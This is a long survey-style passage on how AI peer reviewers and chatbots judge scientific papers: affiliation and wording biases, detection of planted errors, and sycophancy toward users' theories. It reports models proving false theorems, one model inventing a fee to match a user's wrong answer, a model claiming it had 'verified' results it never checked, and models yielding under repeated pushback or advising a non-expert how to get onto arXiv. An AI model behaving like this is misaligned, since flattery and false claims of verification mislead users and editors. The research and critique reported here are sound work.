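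The machine-written papers reported results that the system had predicted, because running the experiments would have taken too long. A reviewer who reads only the text can't easily discover this, and a human referee might miss it too. Even so, the AI reviewers gave better scores to papers whose experiments nobody had run, which is a serious case of false credit.

Human judges then compared the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps. They chose the human paper 57% of the time and the machine-written one 33%. Because the researchers picked pairs in which the AI reviewer had strongly favoured the machine-written paper, the result shows that people can disagree with the AI reviewer, but not how often they would.

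Polishing had a smaller effect. When a model reworded 40% of the text in human-written papers, their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, just under the acceptance threshold of 6. An author who doesn't use a chatbot would miss a gain of that size.

*LLM-REVal* also found that, among the human papers, those with more negative words in their abstracts got lower scores. These were typically papers about bias, risk or attacks on AI systems. The result might matter for unconventional claims, because someone who argues that an accepted theory is wrong will also use negative words. But this is only a correlation in 100 papers, and the lower-scoring papers may have been weaker for other reasons.

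### Prestigious universities and long publication lists

Experiments on identity keep the text the same and change the author line. *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, each with an invented author from one of eight highly ranked or eight lower-ranked universities. All nine models favoured the highly ranked group. With Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, the higher-ranked affiliation won 25% of the comparisons on accepted papers and the lower-ranked one won 7%, with the rest tied. Llama 3.1 70B, however, gave both versions the same score in more than 95% of comparisons.

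A model can favor an affiliation even when its whole-number scores are tied. Suppose it assigns a 60% probability to a score of 6 and 40% to a score of 5 when the author is from a famous university, and 55% and 45% otherwise. It gives a 6 both times, but its expected score is 5.60 in the first case and 5.55 in the second. *Justice in Judgment* also compared expected scores for the seven models that revealed such probabilities. With Ministral 8B, a small model, the higher-ranked affiliation received the higher whole-number score in 4% of comparisons on accepted papers, but the higher expected score in 69%. This is good evidence that affiliation affects the model's calculations, but it doesn't show that the effect is large, because even a difference of 0.01 points counts as a higher expected score.

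Some reviews mentioned the affiliation openly. One called the authors' affiliation with Carnegie Mellon University "a good sign". Another listed the University of Lagos as a minor concern because the university might lack resources.

The test closest to the outsider case described the author as having either 100 publications at leading venues or none. Depending on the model, the well-published author got the higher score in roughly 20% to 50% of comparisons, and the reverse was rare. Senior researchers also did better than undergraduates. However, these contrasts are extreme. None compared an ordinary specialist with a self-taught author, and no model was given a description like "composer with no formal training in physics".

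Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, measured the affiliation effect more precisely, but with only one model, GPT-4o-mini, and ten papers already published in *PNAS*, a leading general science journal. They collected 402,500 responses to these papers under invented author names. When the author was listed at one of two little-known state universities instead of Harvard or Stanford, quality scores fell by 1.0% when the model acted as editor and by 0.6% when it acted as reviewer. The rejection rate rose from 6.7% to 7.2%, a barely statistically significant difference. Most published papers are far from the rejection threshold, so affiliation might change more decisions on weaker papers.

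Removing the author's name doesn't always hide who wrote a paper. GPT-4o-mini initially identified who wrote six of the ten papers, because earlier versions or press coverage had appeared before its training ended. Howell and colleagues had to change titles and abstracts to prevent this. A model can recognise a preprint from a well-known group, but probably not one from an outsider.

### A study that found no affiliation bias

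*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research* (2026), by contrast, found no statistically significant association between affiliation and verdict in any of five open models, and the measured associations were all very weak. The models judged 200 papers on organ transplantation three times each, with a prestigious affiliation, a less prestigious one or none.

| | *Justice in Judgment* | Howell and colleagues | Transplantation study |
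| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models | Nine | GPT-4o-mini | Five open models |
| Papers | 252 machine learning submissions | 10 published papers from three broad fields | 200 published transplantation papers |
| Task | Score from 1 to 10 | Score from 1 to 100, and reject or not | Guess which quarter of the journal rankings the paper appeared in |
| Affiliations compared | Eight higher-ranked and eight lower-ranked universities | Harvard and Stanford against two little-known universities | US National Institutes of Health against Walter Reed Army Institute |
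| Result | Prestige favoured by every model | Small penalty for low prestige | No significant effect |

The task probably explains much of the disagreement. The models had to guess a journal's rank, which is different from judging a paper, and they did it badly. Their best rate of exact answers was 35%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They also put most papers in one or two of the four categories, so a small change in a model's assessment would rarely change its answer. Similarly, Llama 3.1 70B nearly always gave tied scores in *Justice in Judgment*.

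The contrast between affiliations was also weaker. Walter Reed ranked last on the researchers' list, but it is a well-known military research institute, so there is little reason to expect its name to lower a model's scores. The field is a less likely explanation, because Howell and colleagues found lower editor scores for low-prestige authors in the physical, biological and social sciences.

In the transplantation study, all five models also placed more papers in the top half of the rankings with the prestigious affiliation than with the less prestigious one (53.6% against 51.5% across the models). Such a small difference could be chance, and the statistical test was poorly suited to detecting it because it treated the three versions of each paper as unrelated. The study rules out a large bias in these models on this task, but not one as small as Howell and colleagues found.

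All three studies used models from 2024 or early 2025, so the size of the bias in newer ones is uncertain.

### Bias compared with noise

Howell and colleagues measured an affiliation effect of at most 1 point out of 100, or 0.1 on a ten-point scale. The gap between scores for confident and hedged wording ranged from 0.14 to 0.78 points, depending on the model. For every model, this gap was smaller than the standard deviation of its scores on identical text. The gap was close to the standard deviation for Gemma, GLM and Sonnet 4.6, but less than a fifth of it for Gemini.

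An author can't detect biases of this size from a single review, because a score lowered by bias looks the same as one lowered by chance. Averaging 16 reviews of the same paper would cut the random variation in Gemini's scores from a standard deviation of 1.24 to 0.31, but it wouldn't reduce the 0.22-point penalty for hedging, since all 16 reviews would share it.

Adding other models helps less than one might hope, because all six models in the wording experiment leaned the same way. Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores, so a panel of AI reviewers may agree partly because its members share preferences. Human referees are also biased, including a strong bias toward famous authors, but different people's errors are more likely to cancel out.

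### The careful outsider

Suppose two outsiders run the same experiment on humming and memory and get the same data. One writes that humming "may improve recall, at least in this small sample". The other writes that humming improves recall. The first is more accurate, because a single small study can't establish an unlikely claim. But in these experiments, AI reviewers tended to give the second wording higher scores, including for soundness and evidence.

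A penalty for hedging does more harm to unconventional claims than to ordinary ones, because the less likely a claim is, the more doubt an honest author should express. The authors most affected are those who understand how surprising their result is. The penalty can also count against authors who state the strongest objection and the limits of their evidence, which is a useful sign of competence. *LLM-REVal* cites earlier research in which AI reviewers gave too much weight to limitations that authors had disclosed. An overconfident author who leaves out the limitations may get undeserved credit.

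The size of this penalty for outsiders is a guess, because all the wording experiments used machine learning papers, mostly by people trained in the field, and none used claims that specialists would find unlikely. The hedged versions were also unusually tentative, so an author who states each limitation once and plainly would probably face a smaller penalty.

An editor can still check an individual report for this problem. An AI reviewer that calls the evidence weak should name a specific flaw, such as a missing control group, a sample that is too small or a conclusion that goes beyond the data. If it cites only the author's own expressions of doubt, the editor should ask for another review of the evidence.

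## Whether AI reviewers find the errors that matter

AI reviewers' preference for confident wording would do less damage if they reliably found decisive errors, because a confident paper with a broken argument would still fail. Researchers have tested this by planting errors in papers and by asking scientists to grade AI reviewers' criticisms one at a time. Older models missed most of the planted errors, while the best systems of 2026 find roughly 70% to 80%.

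### Broken reasoning and harmless edits

Dycke and Gurevych took 133 accepted papers on AI and language processing and had a language model produce 391 versions with broken reasoning. Following their model of soundness, the edits made the papers' claims no longer match their results. One paper reported a method that raised accuracy on a set of maths problems by 5%, and the altered version added "an even greater improvement of 7%" that no experiment had found. In another, the edit lowered a consistency score in a table from 0.907 to 0.807, so that it no longer supported the paper's conclusion. Other edits presented correlations as causes or removed the conditions on a claim.

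They also made 540 versions with harmless edits. Some switched sentences between the active and passive voice, some changed American spelling to British, and some added stray spaces and moved tables and captions to the end. The rest had minor spelling and grammar mistakes in a fifth of their paragraphs.

Twelve AI reviewers then reviewed the original papers and the altered versions. Dycke and Gurevych compared each pair of reviews by the number of comments about soundness, the share of positive statements and the overall score. Broken reasoning should add comments about soundness, make the review less positive and lower the score, all by more than harmless edits do. None of the 12 systems showed a statistically significant difference on any measure. Before the correction for multiple testing, two of the 36 comparisons had p-values below .05, about what chance alone would produce.

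This null result could also mean the measures were too crude to detect anything. To rule that out, Dycke and Gurevych built an artificial ideal reviewer. It reworded GPT-4o-mini's review of each original paper for every altered version. If a version had broken reasoning, the reviewer also added a comment naming the fault and lowered the score by a random amount. All three measures showed a clear difference for this reviewer.

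That confirms the test can detect a reviewer that always reacts, but it could still miss one that reacts only occasionally. Suppose a reviewer's scores vary by about one point between harmless versions, and it takes off one point whenever it notices a fault. If it notices one fault in ten, its average score falls by only 0.1 points, which a test with about 930 altered papers would probably miss. If it notices three in ten, the test would probably detect the drop. So the reviewers may have caught a few of the faults, but probably not many.

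The experiment has other limits. The reviewers didn't see the papers' appendices, and models with short context windows got shortened papers, so the contradicting evidence may sometimes have been missing. Experts who checked a sample of the edits thought that about 90% of them damaged the paper's soundness, but they often disagreed with one another.

The harmless edits come closest to directly testing how AI reviewers react to typos, and they barely changed the average score for most systems. However, Dycke and Gurevych report all four kinds of harmless edit together, so the average could hide a small penalty for spelling mistakes.

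The content of the reviews changed much more than the scores. Depending on the system, only 27% to 57% of the points raised in either the review of the original or the review of a harmlessly edited version appeared in both. Some of that difference is random variation, and some is measurement error, since the program that matched the points was right about 78% of the time. Still, an author who corrects the spelling and resubmits could get roughly the same score with a largely new list of complaints.

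### What newer models catch

Most of the models in that experiment date from 2024 and early 2025. The 2026 tests below don't repeat its comparison with harmless edits. They ask something simpler, which is whether a review mentions a particular planted error. (Planting errors also means that a reviewer with web access can't just look them up, as *Beyond Imitation* (2026) points out about its own benchmark of inserted contradictions.)

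In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026), two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, reviewed 55 machine learning papers containing 145 errors that a careful reader could have detected from the papers alone. They found 12.1% of the errors, or 22.2% when told to cross-check numbers, figures and text. Without that instruction, neither model noticed when a paper reversed the direction of a trend, for example by saying that accuracy fell when its tables showed a rise.

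*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on papers from eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. The best system was OpenAIReview running GPT-5.5, which reads a paper one passage at a time and compares each passage with its neighbours and a running summary of earlier definitions and claims. It found 71.6% of the planted errors overall, including 85% of the errors in experimental design or analysis and 83% of the false claims. It also found 70% of the errors in reasoning, such as circular arguments and missing cases, a big change from the earlier null result. However, the percentages for that category are all multiples of ten, so it probably contained only about ten errors.

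The same system found only 47% of small changes to formulas, such as a flipped sign or a wrong subscript. Catching these errors sometimes requires redoing the derivation, because the surrounding text doesn't always make clear that a minus sign should be a plus.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning papers and tested 12 systems. One was their own, Skepthical, which checks equations with algebra software, recalculates numbers with code and reads the cited papers.

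| Test | Errors planted in | Best result | Lowest result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alharbi | 55 machine learning papers | 22% (two older models, told to cross-check) | 12% (same models, ordinary instructions) |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 24 papers from eight fields | 72% (OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5) | 12% (another open system with a small Gemini model) |
| Litvak | 10 psychology papers | 71% (GPT-5.5) | 30% (Reviewer3, a commercial tool) |
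| Zubeldia and colleagues | 15 astrophysics papers | 71% (Skepthical) | 1% (OpenReviewer, a small model trained on past reviews) |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 15 machine learning papers | 81% (GPT-5.5 with long instructions) | 2% (OpenReviewer) |

AI reviewers therefore range from systems that find most of the planted errors to systems that find almost none. Even leading models differ widely. Given the same one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. OpenReviewer was trained on about 79,000 human reviews of machine learning papers but found almost none of the errors in that field, so training a model to write like a referee evidently doesn't teach it to check a paper.

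These percentages don't measure how many decisive errors a system would find. Zubeldia and colleagues graded errors as subtle, clear or blatant, and nearly every system found more of the blatant ones. But the grades mostly describe how conspicuous an error is. A typo counts as subtle in one category, and percentages that add up to more than 100 count as blatant, although correcting them may not affect the main claim. A system could score well if it caught every typo but missed some of the broken proofs.

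Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. The models found nearly every error in Litvak's first set, and the test became hard only when Litvak deleted information instead. In one paper, Litvak removed the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. No system's review mentioned that there might be others, although an author who measured ten things and reported only the one that worked would leave the same gap.

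### False alarms

A reviewer can raise its detection rate by making more comments. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on ten papers and found 71 planted errors. Nobody checked the other comments, many of which may be right, since the original papers had faults too. But an editor would have to read about 50 comments per paper to find the roughly seven that matched planted errors.

Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms by running the reviewers on clean copies of the papers. For most systems, fewer than 10% of objections were clearly false. Objections to the mathematics were much less reliable. Across the leading systems, 30% of these were false for the astrophysics papers and 67% for the machine learning papers, compared with 3% of general objections. Skepthical's own mathematics module did the checking, so the figures may be off. Even so, neither someone with an unusual derivation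 nor the editor should accept an AI reviewer's claim that an equation is wrong without seeing the correct version worked out.

When Nguyen and colleagues opened their system to the public, people voted on 690 of its comments and liked 407 of them. A language model classed 39% of the 283 disliked comments as false alarms, 17% as nitpicks, 15% as unreasonable requests for detail, and 22% as correct points that the author had dismissed.

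### What 45 scientists thought of the criticisms

In a study by Kim and colleagues, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' referees and from three AI reviewers, which read the same version of each manuscript as the referees and could open its supplementary files and code. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct and rated the significance of the correct ones from 0 to 2. For those rated above 0, they also judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. They also chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

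| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance | Enough evidence | Correct, highly significant and well evidenced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best human | 92% | 1.39 | 92% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 1.61 | 97% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 1.53 | 97% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 1.56 | 90% | 50% |
| Worst human | 79% | 1.30 | 90% | 36% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct points tended to be more important. On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 beat the best human reviewer by a statistically significant margin, and the other two AI reviewers scored about the same as that reviewer. The scientists particularly valued the AI reviewers' statistical checks and their reading of the authors' code, which human referees seldom have time for.

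The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper. Kim and colleagues regard this cap as a handicap for the AI, but it also favours the AI when reviewers are compared by the share of their criticisms that passed all three tests, because a reviewer limited to five points leaves out the weaker ones. The best human reviewers made about two and a half times as many criticisms as GPT-5.2, and about twice as many that passed all three tests. The significance ratings are also rough, because two scientists rating the same criticism chose the same level only 60% of the time.

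Of the human criticisms that passed all three tests (correct, important and well supported), a single AI reviewer raised 36%. Three AI reviewers together raised 59% and missed the other 41%.

Kim and colleagues turned their ratings into an automatic benchmark, PeerReview Bench, which covers 78 of the papers. It measures an AI reviewer's *precision*, the share of its criticisms that pass all three tests, and its *recall*, the share of the good human criticisms that the AI reviewer also raises. GPT-5.4 had 94% precision but only 27% recall. Allowing it 15 criticisms per paper instead of five raised its recall to 42% without reducing its precision.

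The precision scores may be too high, because a language model now rates the criticisms. It approved 89% of GPT-5.2's criticisms, whereas the scientists had approved 60%. The recall figures are more informative, because they are based on criticisms that scientists had approved.

### Right about the facts, wrong about how much they matter

The scientists also wrote free-text comments, 260 of which described a weakness of the AI reviewers. The most common complaint, with 54 comments, was that the reviewer had treated normal practice in the field as a fault. Another 46 concerned demands that were too harsh or beyond the paper's scope. In these cases the reviewer usually had its facts right but misjudged their severity. Misreading came third, with 37 comments. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 criticised an air pollution paper for ignoring a known bias in climate models, although the paper gave the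 equation it used to correct that bias.

GPT-5.2, for example, misjudged the severity of an omission when it reviewed a particle physics paper from the LHCb experiment at CERN. It objected that outsiders couldn't reproduce the analysis because the paper didn't list certain values fixed using simulations. That was true, but the scientist who rated the criticism called it irrelevant to this paper, explaining that CERN keeps such information internally and doesn't expect authors to publish it.

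"Irrelevant" is perhaps too strong, since a reader outside CERN could reasonably want those values. Leaving them out is acceptable because physicists inside the collaboration have the files and can check one another's work. Someone working alone has no such colleagues, so the same gap in an outsider's paper would be a good reason to ask for the missing values, but not evidence that the result is wrong.

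This fault could harm unconventional work more than ordinary work, even if the AI reviewer makes the same demands of both. An editor who knows particle physics can dismiss the objection to the LHCb paper. But if a paper belongs to no established field, nobody can say which demands are normal, and the author is left with a long list of apparent failings. This is an inference, because all 82 papers appeared in respected journals and none contained the kind of unconventional claim this report is about.

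Teaching AI reviewers the norms of each field would fix the LHCb case but might make things worse for outsiders. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, showed models two plans for the same experiment, one from a published machine learning paper and one with an added flaw, and asked which was sounder. The flaw typically changed only 2% of the text. Claude Opus 5 chose the sound plan, whichever came first, in 77.9% of 1,858 pairs, where guessing would give 25%. (A perfect judge wouldn't reach 100%, because about 14% of the pairs were probably invalid.)

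Models sometimes chose the flawed plan because it looked more conventional. One model praised a flawed plan for following common practice in its subfield and marked the sound plan down as less standard. Another identified that a plan leaked information it shouldn't have, but chose it because it disclosed the leak. Ebadian and colleagues don't report how common these mistakes were, but the first should worry unconventional authors most, because the model treated familiarity as evidence of soundness.

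It is better to judge each demand by whether meeting it could change the main claim. If an outsider reports that humming improves memory, a reviewer might ask for brain scans and a comparison group. The claim that people remembered more words doesn't depend on brain scans. But the lack of a comparison group may be a decisive objection, because the improvement could come from practice at the memory test.

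### Weak papers with high scores

Many AI reviewers score papers too generously. Alharbi's two models gave average scores between 7.0 and 8.1 to every group of papers, including clear rejections that human reviewers had scored at 3.4. An AI "editor" that read the reviews matched the conference's decisions 60.6% of the time. So did a rule that accepted any paper with an average AI score of 6 or more, probably because both accepted nearly everything.

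*Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, 2025) found the same with nine open models. Their scores were off by 4.5 to 6.2 points on average for papers that humans had scored between 0 and 3, but by about one point or less for papers that humans had scored at 7 or above. The smaller error is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because a program that gave every paper an 8 would also be close on the good ones.

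Newer models don't all share this fault. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models with human reviewers on 898 papers. Llama 3.3 scored papers 1.5 to 2.4 points higher than people did, depending on the conference, but GPT-5.4 scored them about half a point lower at two of the three conferences. The models devoted a smaller share of their criticism to clarity than people did (15 percentage points smaller for GPT-5.4), and many devoted a larger share to reproducibility. An AI reviewer may therefore complain less than a person would about an outsider's clumsy writing, and more about missing details.

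A low human score doesn't prove that a paper is unsound, so these studies only suggest that bad papers get through. The more direct evidence is that AI reviewers preferred machine-written papers whose experiments nobody had run, and that broken reasoning didn't lower scores in Dycke and Gurevych's experiment. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) found one way this can happen. When authors improved only a paper's presentation, AI reviewers repeated the paper's description of its own strengths, and scores rose by 1.21 points on average.

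### How good criticisms and missed errors fit together

The results seem to conflict. AI reviewers did not react to broken reasoning in one experiment, but GPT-5.5 caught most of it in another, and scientists rated GPT-5.2's criticisms above those of the best human referee.

Better models probably explain much of the difference, since the older ones in Alharbi's test also missed nearly everything. But the studies also measured different things. Dycke and Gurevych tested whether a fault changed the review as a whole, while the 2026 benchmarks measured whether any comment mentioned it. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 makes about 19 comments on a typical paper, so it could mention a decisive error in one of them and still leave an editor thinking the paper needs only minor revisions. Neither Nguyen and colleagues nor Zubeldia and colleagues tested whether finding an error changed the verdict, so newer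 models might still fail the older test.

The scientists' ratings instead measure the quality of the criticisms a reviewer makes. Suppose a paper has one decisive error and a dozen real but lesser faults. A reviewer who accurately describes five of the lesser faults, with good evidence, would score very well on precision despite missing the reason to reject the paper.

For an unconventional claim, the errors a reviewer misses matter more than the average quality of its comments. In the earlier worked example, one claim in 1,000 was right and only 2% of wrong claims passed the check. If an AI reviewer instead misses 30% of decisive errors, and each wrong paper has one, then 30% of wrong claims pass. With 95% of right claims still passing, a pass multiplies the odds that a claim is right by about 3 (95/30) instead of 47.5, which raises its chance of being right from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in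 300. If each wrong paper has two decisive errors and the reviewer's misses are independent, 9% of wrong claims pass, and the chance rises to about 1 in 100. A favourable report from even a good AI reviewer is therefore modest evidence for a claim that started out very unlikely.

An unfavourable report can be much stronger evidence, but only if it names a decisive error that someone can confirm. Its length is little guide to a paper's quality. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 made an average of 22 comments on weaker machine-learning conference papers from 2021 and 2022, and 16 on papers from the same years that had received awards, high scores or many citations. An outsider's paper that gets 16 objections has therefore done no worse than those stronger papers, unless one of the objections refutes its main claim.

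## When an outsider asks an AI assistant for an opinion

An outsider can also skip the journals and ask a chatbot for its opinion of a theory. Before the web, outsiders mailed their theories to academics, who nearly always threw them away unread, according to The NESS's *The New Crank Assault on Scientists* (2025). A chatbot reads whatever it gets and answers at once. The more likely error here is giving a theory undeserved credit, largely because of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear.

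Singh describes an experiment in which the son of Paul Ginsparg, the physicist who co-founded arXiv, asked a chatbot how to publicise "my new theory of the universe" without giving it any technical content. In under five minutes, the chatbot produced an abstract, a complete paper with figures and references, and instructions for submitting to arXiv. When he asked whether his lack of expertise would be a problem, it advised him to register with an institutional email address.

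Training is part of the cause, because developers tune chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) cites earlier research in which people, and the models trained to predict their ratings, sometimes rated persuasive answers above true ones.

### Proofs of false statements

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence, because experts can establish beforehand that a statement is false. Petrov and colleagues had a language model turn problems from 2025 high-school competitions into plausible falsehoods, which a medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad then checked and refined. For example, one original problem was to prove that a certain polynomial has a non-real root, and the altered version was to prove that it has none. They asked ten models to prove 504 of these false statements. GPT-5 did best but produced a "proof"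 for 29% of them, while DeepSeek-V3.1 did so for 70%.

Some of this comes from a lack of ability rather than sycophancy. On the proof problems, GPT-5 went along with 48% of the false statements when it couldn't solve the original problem, and 22% when it could. But models also miss falsehoods they could have caught. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of going along with false statements fell by about 34 percentage points when it was told to check the statement before proving it.

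In another experiment, closer to the outsider's situation, Petrov and colleagues edited the conversation so that a model appeared to have proposed the false theorem itself, then asked it for a proof. Models accepted the false theorem even more often, by up to 15.6 percentage points. Someone who has spent weeks developing a theory with a chatbot, and then asks the same chatbot whether the theory is sound, is likewise asking it to review work it helped produce.

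Stronger models do better, but a model that is good at mathematics can still do badly. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports a harder version of the test, using 87 false statements made from the abstracts of papers posted between February and April 2026. A model passed if it recognised the statement as false or admitted that it couldn't prove it.

| Model | Score on the 2026 USA Math Olympiad | False research statements it didn't claim to prove |
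| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 60.7% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as GPT-5.5 at the olympiad but claimed to prove 62% of the false statements, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5. Models released since then may well do better. The prompts in both tests also request a proof, which presupposes that the statement is true. A neutral question might get a more careful answer, but people who bring a theory to a chatbot usually presuppose that it is true too.

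Large models mostly resist false claims on easy questions. When *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) inserted false expert assertions into simple word problems, accuracy fell by only 3% on average, though one small Llama model lost 17%. But in one case from *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026), GPT-5.1 correctly calculated that eight apples at $2 each cost $16, then answered $19 because the user had, inventing a $3 charge for shopping bags to explain the difference.

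Training a model to be more sceptical can make it reject too many true claims. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Euston*, trained a small model on matched pairs of true and false mathematical statements. Afterwards it rejected 79% of the false statements, up from 38%, but also 51.5% of the true ones, up from 38.5%. Its approval therefore multiplies the odds that a statement is true by only about 2.3, which would raise a claim's chance of being true from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 430.

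### What persistence does

Outsiders rarely ask only one question, and a model may change its first answer when they push back. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) describes a model that corrected the belief that swimming right after a meal causes dangerous cramps, maintained its position through three rounds of pushback, then gave in on the fifth turn.

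Experts see this too. Schwartz, a Harvard physicist, supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a particle physics calculation that took 110 drafts. He found that if he pressed it long enough on a point, it would give the answer he seemed to want, justified or not. It also reported that it had "verified" results it hadn't checked.

Alexander Alemi, an Anthropic researcher working in a personal capacity, and Ginsparg tested how 13 models respond when a user persists with a request. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* describes their five classes of request, ranked by malice. In the most innocent class, a user has ideas about how gravity might differ from Einstein's account and asks where ordinary people can post physics theories. In the most malicious, a user wants to submit garbage papers under a competitor's name. GPT-5 refused or redirected every request when asked only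 once. But after simple follow-ups such as "can you tell me more", every model helped with at least some of the requests. The Claude models resisted best, while Grok and early GPT models did worst.

Alemi's employer makes Claude, and Claude Code designed and ran most of the test, so the ranking needs independent confirmation. The test measured help with posting papers, not praise for theories. Telling a curious amateur where to post isn't obviously a failure, although Alemi's website says that such people should ideally be steered away from arXiv. The test is still relevant to theory reviews because it shows that a model can look much safer when answering a single question than it does in a conversation.

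### Advice for people who think they have a breakthrough

In the LessWrong post *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, the blogger eggsyntax (2025) lists warning signs for people who have already had such a conversation. One is that a chatbot confirmed the breakthrough after more than eight turns, or with its memory switched on. It is also a warning sign if the user has never published in the field, if the theory relies on words like "quantum", "fractal" or "emergent", or if the chatbot told the user that their doubts are a sign the theory is valid.

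The advice has three steps:

1. Give a written summary to a different model, with memory and personalisation off, and ask for a critical analysis without revealing whose work it is. Decide beforehand how much its answer will count.
2. Turn the idea into a specific, quantitative hypothesis, publicly register what it predicts, and run an experiment that could prove it wrong.
3. Write the shortest and clearest version possible, link to the evidence, and politely ask people for feedback.

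eggsyntax also warns against taking a critical answer back to the first chatbot, which will probably argue it away. That fits the evidence on persistence. The warning signs are less certain, since nobody has counted how often they appear with right and wrong theories. The post itself adds that a model's involvement is no reason to dismiss an idea.

Readers objected mostly to the second step. Charlie Steiner pointed out that plenty of good science has no hypothesis or experiment of its own. Examples include observational studies, new instruments, and simpler theories that make the same predictions as old ones. Steiner would ask whether the author knows the current state of the field and has compared the idea quantitatively with existing data. eggsyntax agreed with most of this but worried that anyone who had been fooled would seize on the exceptions. Both concerns are reasonable, and an assistant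 can address them by proposing a test suited to the particular claim, which a general guide can't do.

The first step can also fail. One commenter tried the prompt on a self-described "crank-flavored" essay, which argued that ageing protects people from cancer. Gemini 2.5 Pro called it masterful. Claude Opus 4.1 gave it 7 out of 10 for validity but only 2 for novelty, because researchers had studied the idea for decades. eggsyntax told another reader that Gemini would probably come off the list of recommended models. A different commenter suggested asking for earlier work on the idea instead of asking whether it is new, since models readily answer "yes" when asked if an idea is new.

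But another reader recognised their own project in the warning signs and felt "crushed and humiliated", although they thought the chatbot had only helped to organise their reasoning. The experts they wrote to never answered. Even if the project was flawed, the reader couldn't learn from the list which part was wrong.

### A professional physicist and GPT-5

Professionals have this problem too. Brandon Yates's paper drew suspicion because he had no training in physics. But Steve Hsu is a theoretical physicist, and in late 2025 he announced that *Physics Letters B* had published a paper of his whose main idea came from GPT-5.

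The paper is about proposals to make quantum mechanics nonlinear, so that the law governing how a system changes depends on the system's own state. Hsu asked whether such changes are compatible with relativity. In relativity, observers can divide spacetime into successive moments in different ways, and a valid theory has to give the same results whichever division they use. The paper derives conditions for this and concludes that nonlinear terms violate them.

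The physicist Oppenheim (2025), in *We are in the era of Science Slop*, first objected that the question was old. In 1990 Nicolas Gisin and Joe Polchinski had shown that nonlinear quantum mechanics would allow signals faster than light. After a closer look, he raised a more serious objection, that the paper's conditions test for the wrong thing. They detect *nonlocal* changes, in which distant places affect each other directly, but miss changes that are nonlinear but local. By his account, the test looks reasonable at first glance, and its flaw shows only under detailed scrutiny.

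Hsu replied in the comments that physicists still propose nonlinear models and that theorems ruling out a whole class of theories are notoriously hard to establish. He wrote that one current model, by Kaplan and Rajendran, fails his paper's conditions, so the conditions may be more powerful than Oppenheim thinks. His comment is a fair defence of the question, but it doesn't show that local nonlinear changes fail the conditions. In February 2026, *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"*, a formal reply, argued that the paper's central claim is wrong because the nonlinear equation does satisfy the conditions once Hsu's mistakes are corrected. If the critics are right, an expert author and the journal's referees missed a decisive error.

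It also got past the AI checks. The acknowledgements in Hsu's *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (2025) list three models, used mainly to check results, format the text and explore related work. They don't mention that the idea came from GPT-5, which Hsu described in a separate paper. The omission surprised a commenter on Woit's *Theoretical Physics Slop*. Oppenheim then gave the published version to other chatbots. Gemini 3.0 called it a breakthrough, but reversed its assessment when he mentioned the earlier work. GPT-5.1 pointed out that the paper contributed nothing new. None of them identified the problem with the conditions.

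Oppenheim had a similar experience with a *Nature* paper on gravity that he had criticised. Chatbots praised it, couldn't find the mistakes when he told them there were at least two, and agreed that it was fatally flawed once he gave them his critique. But their agreement is no better evidence for his critique than their praise was for the paper. To find out whether their agreement depends on the critique being right, someone would have to give them a wrong one and see whether they agreed with that too.

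Expertise does help if the expert checks everything. Schwartz found that a formula at the start of Claude's calculation was wrong, and everything after it depended on it. The formula looked natural even to him, and confirming the problem took him hours. He also had GPT and Gemini check the details, but in a few places all three models missed the same terms. An outsider who relies on several chatbots has nobody to catch these omissions.

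### What a good answer contains

An assistant could avoid both flattery and dismissal by doing six things, roughly in this order:

1. **State the claim back in a sentence or two.** The author can then correct a misreading before it spoils the rest of the review.
2. **Name the most serious problem first.** A decisive error in the ninth paragraph, after eight paragraphs of encouragement, is easy to miss.
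3. **List the fixable slips separately**, using the sorting procedure described earlier, so that the author doesn't mistake correcting them for answering the main objection.
4. **Report what it checked and what it didn't.** It should use "verified" only for steps it has actually worked through.
5. **Give a calibrated estimate** of the chance that the claim is right. An assistant's estimates are calibrated if about one in 100 of the claims it rates at 1% turn out to be right.
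6. **Propose the cheapest test that could refute the claim**, preferably one the author can do without trusting the assistant.

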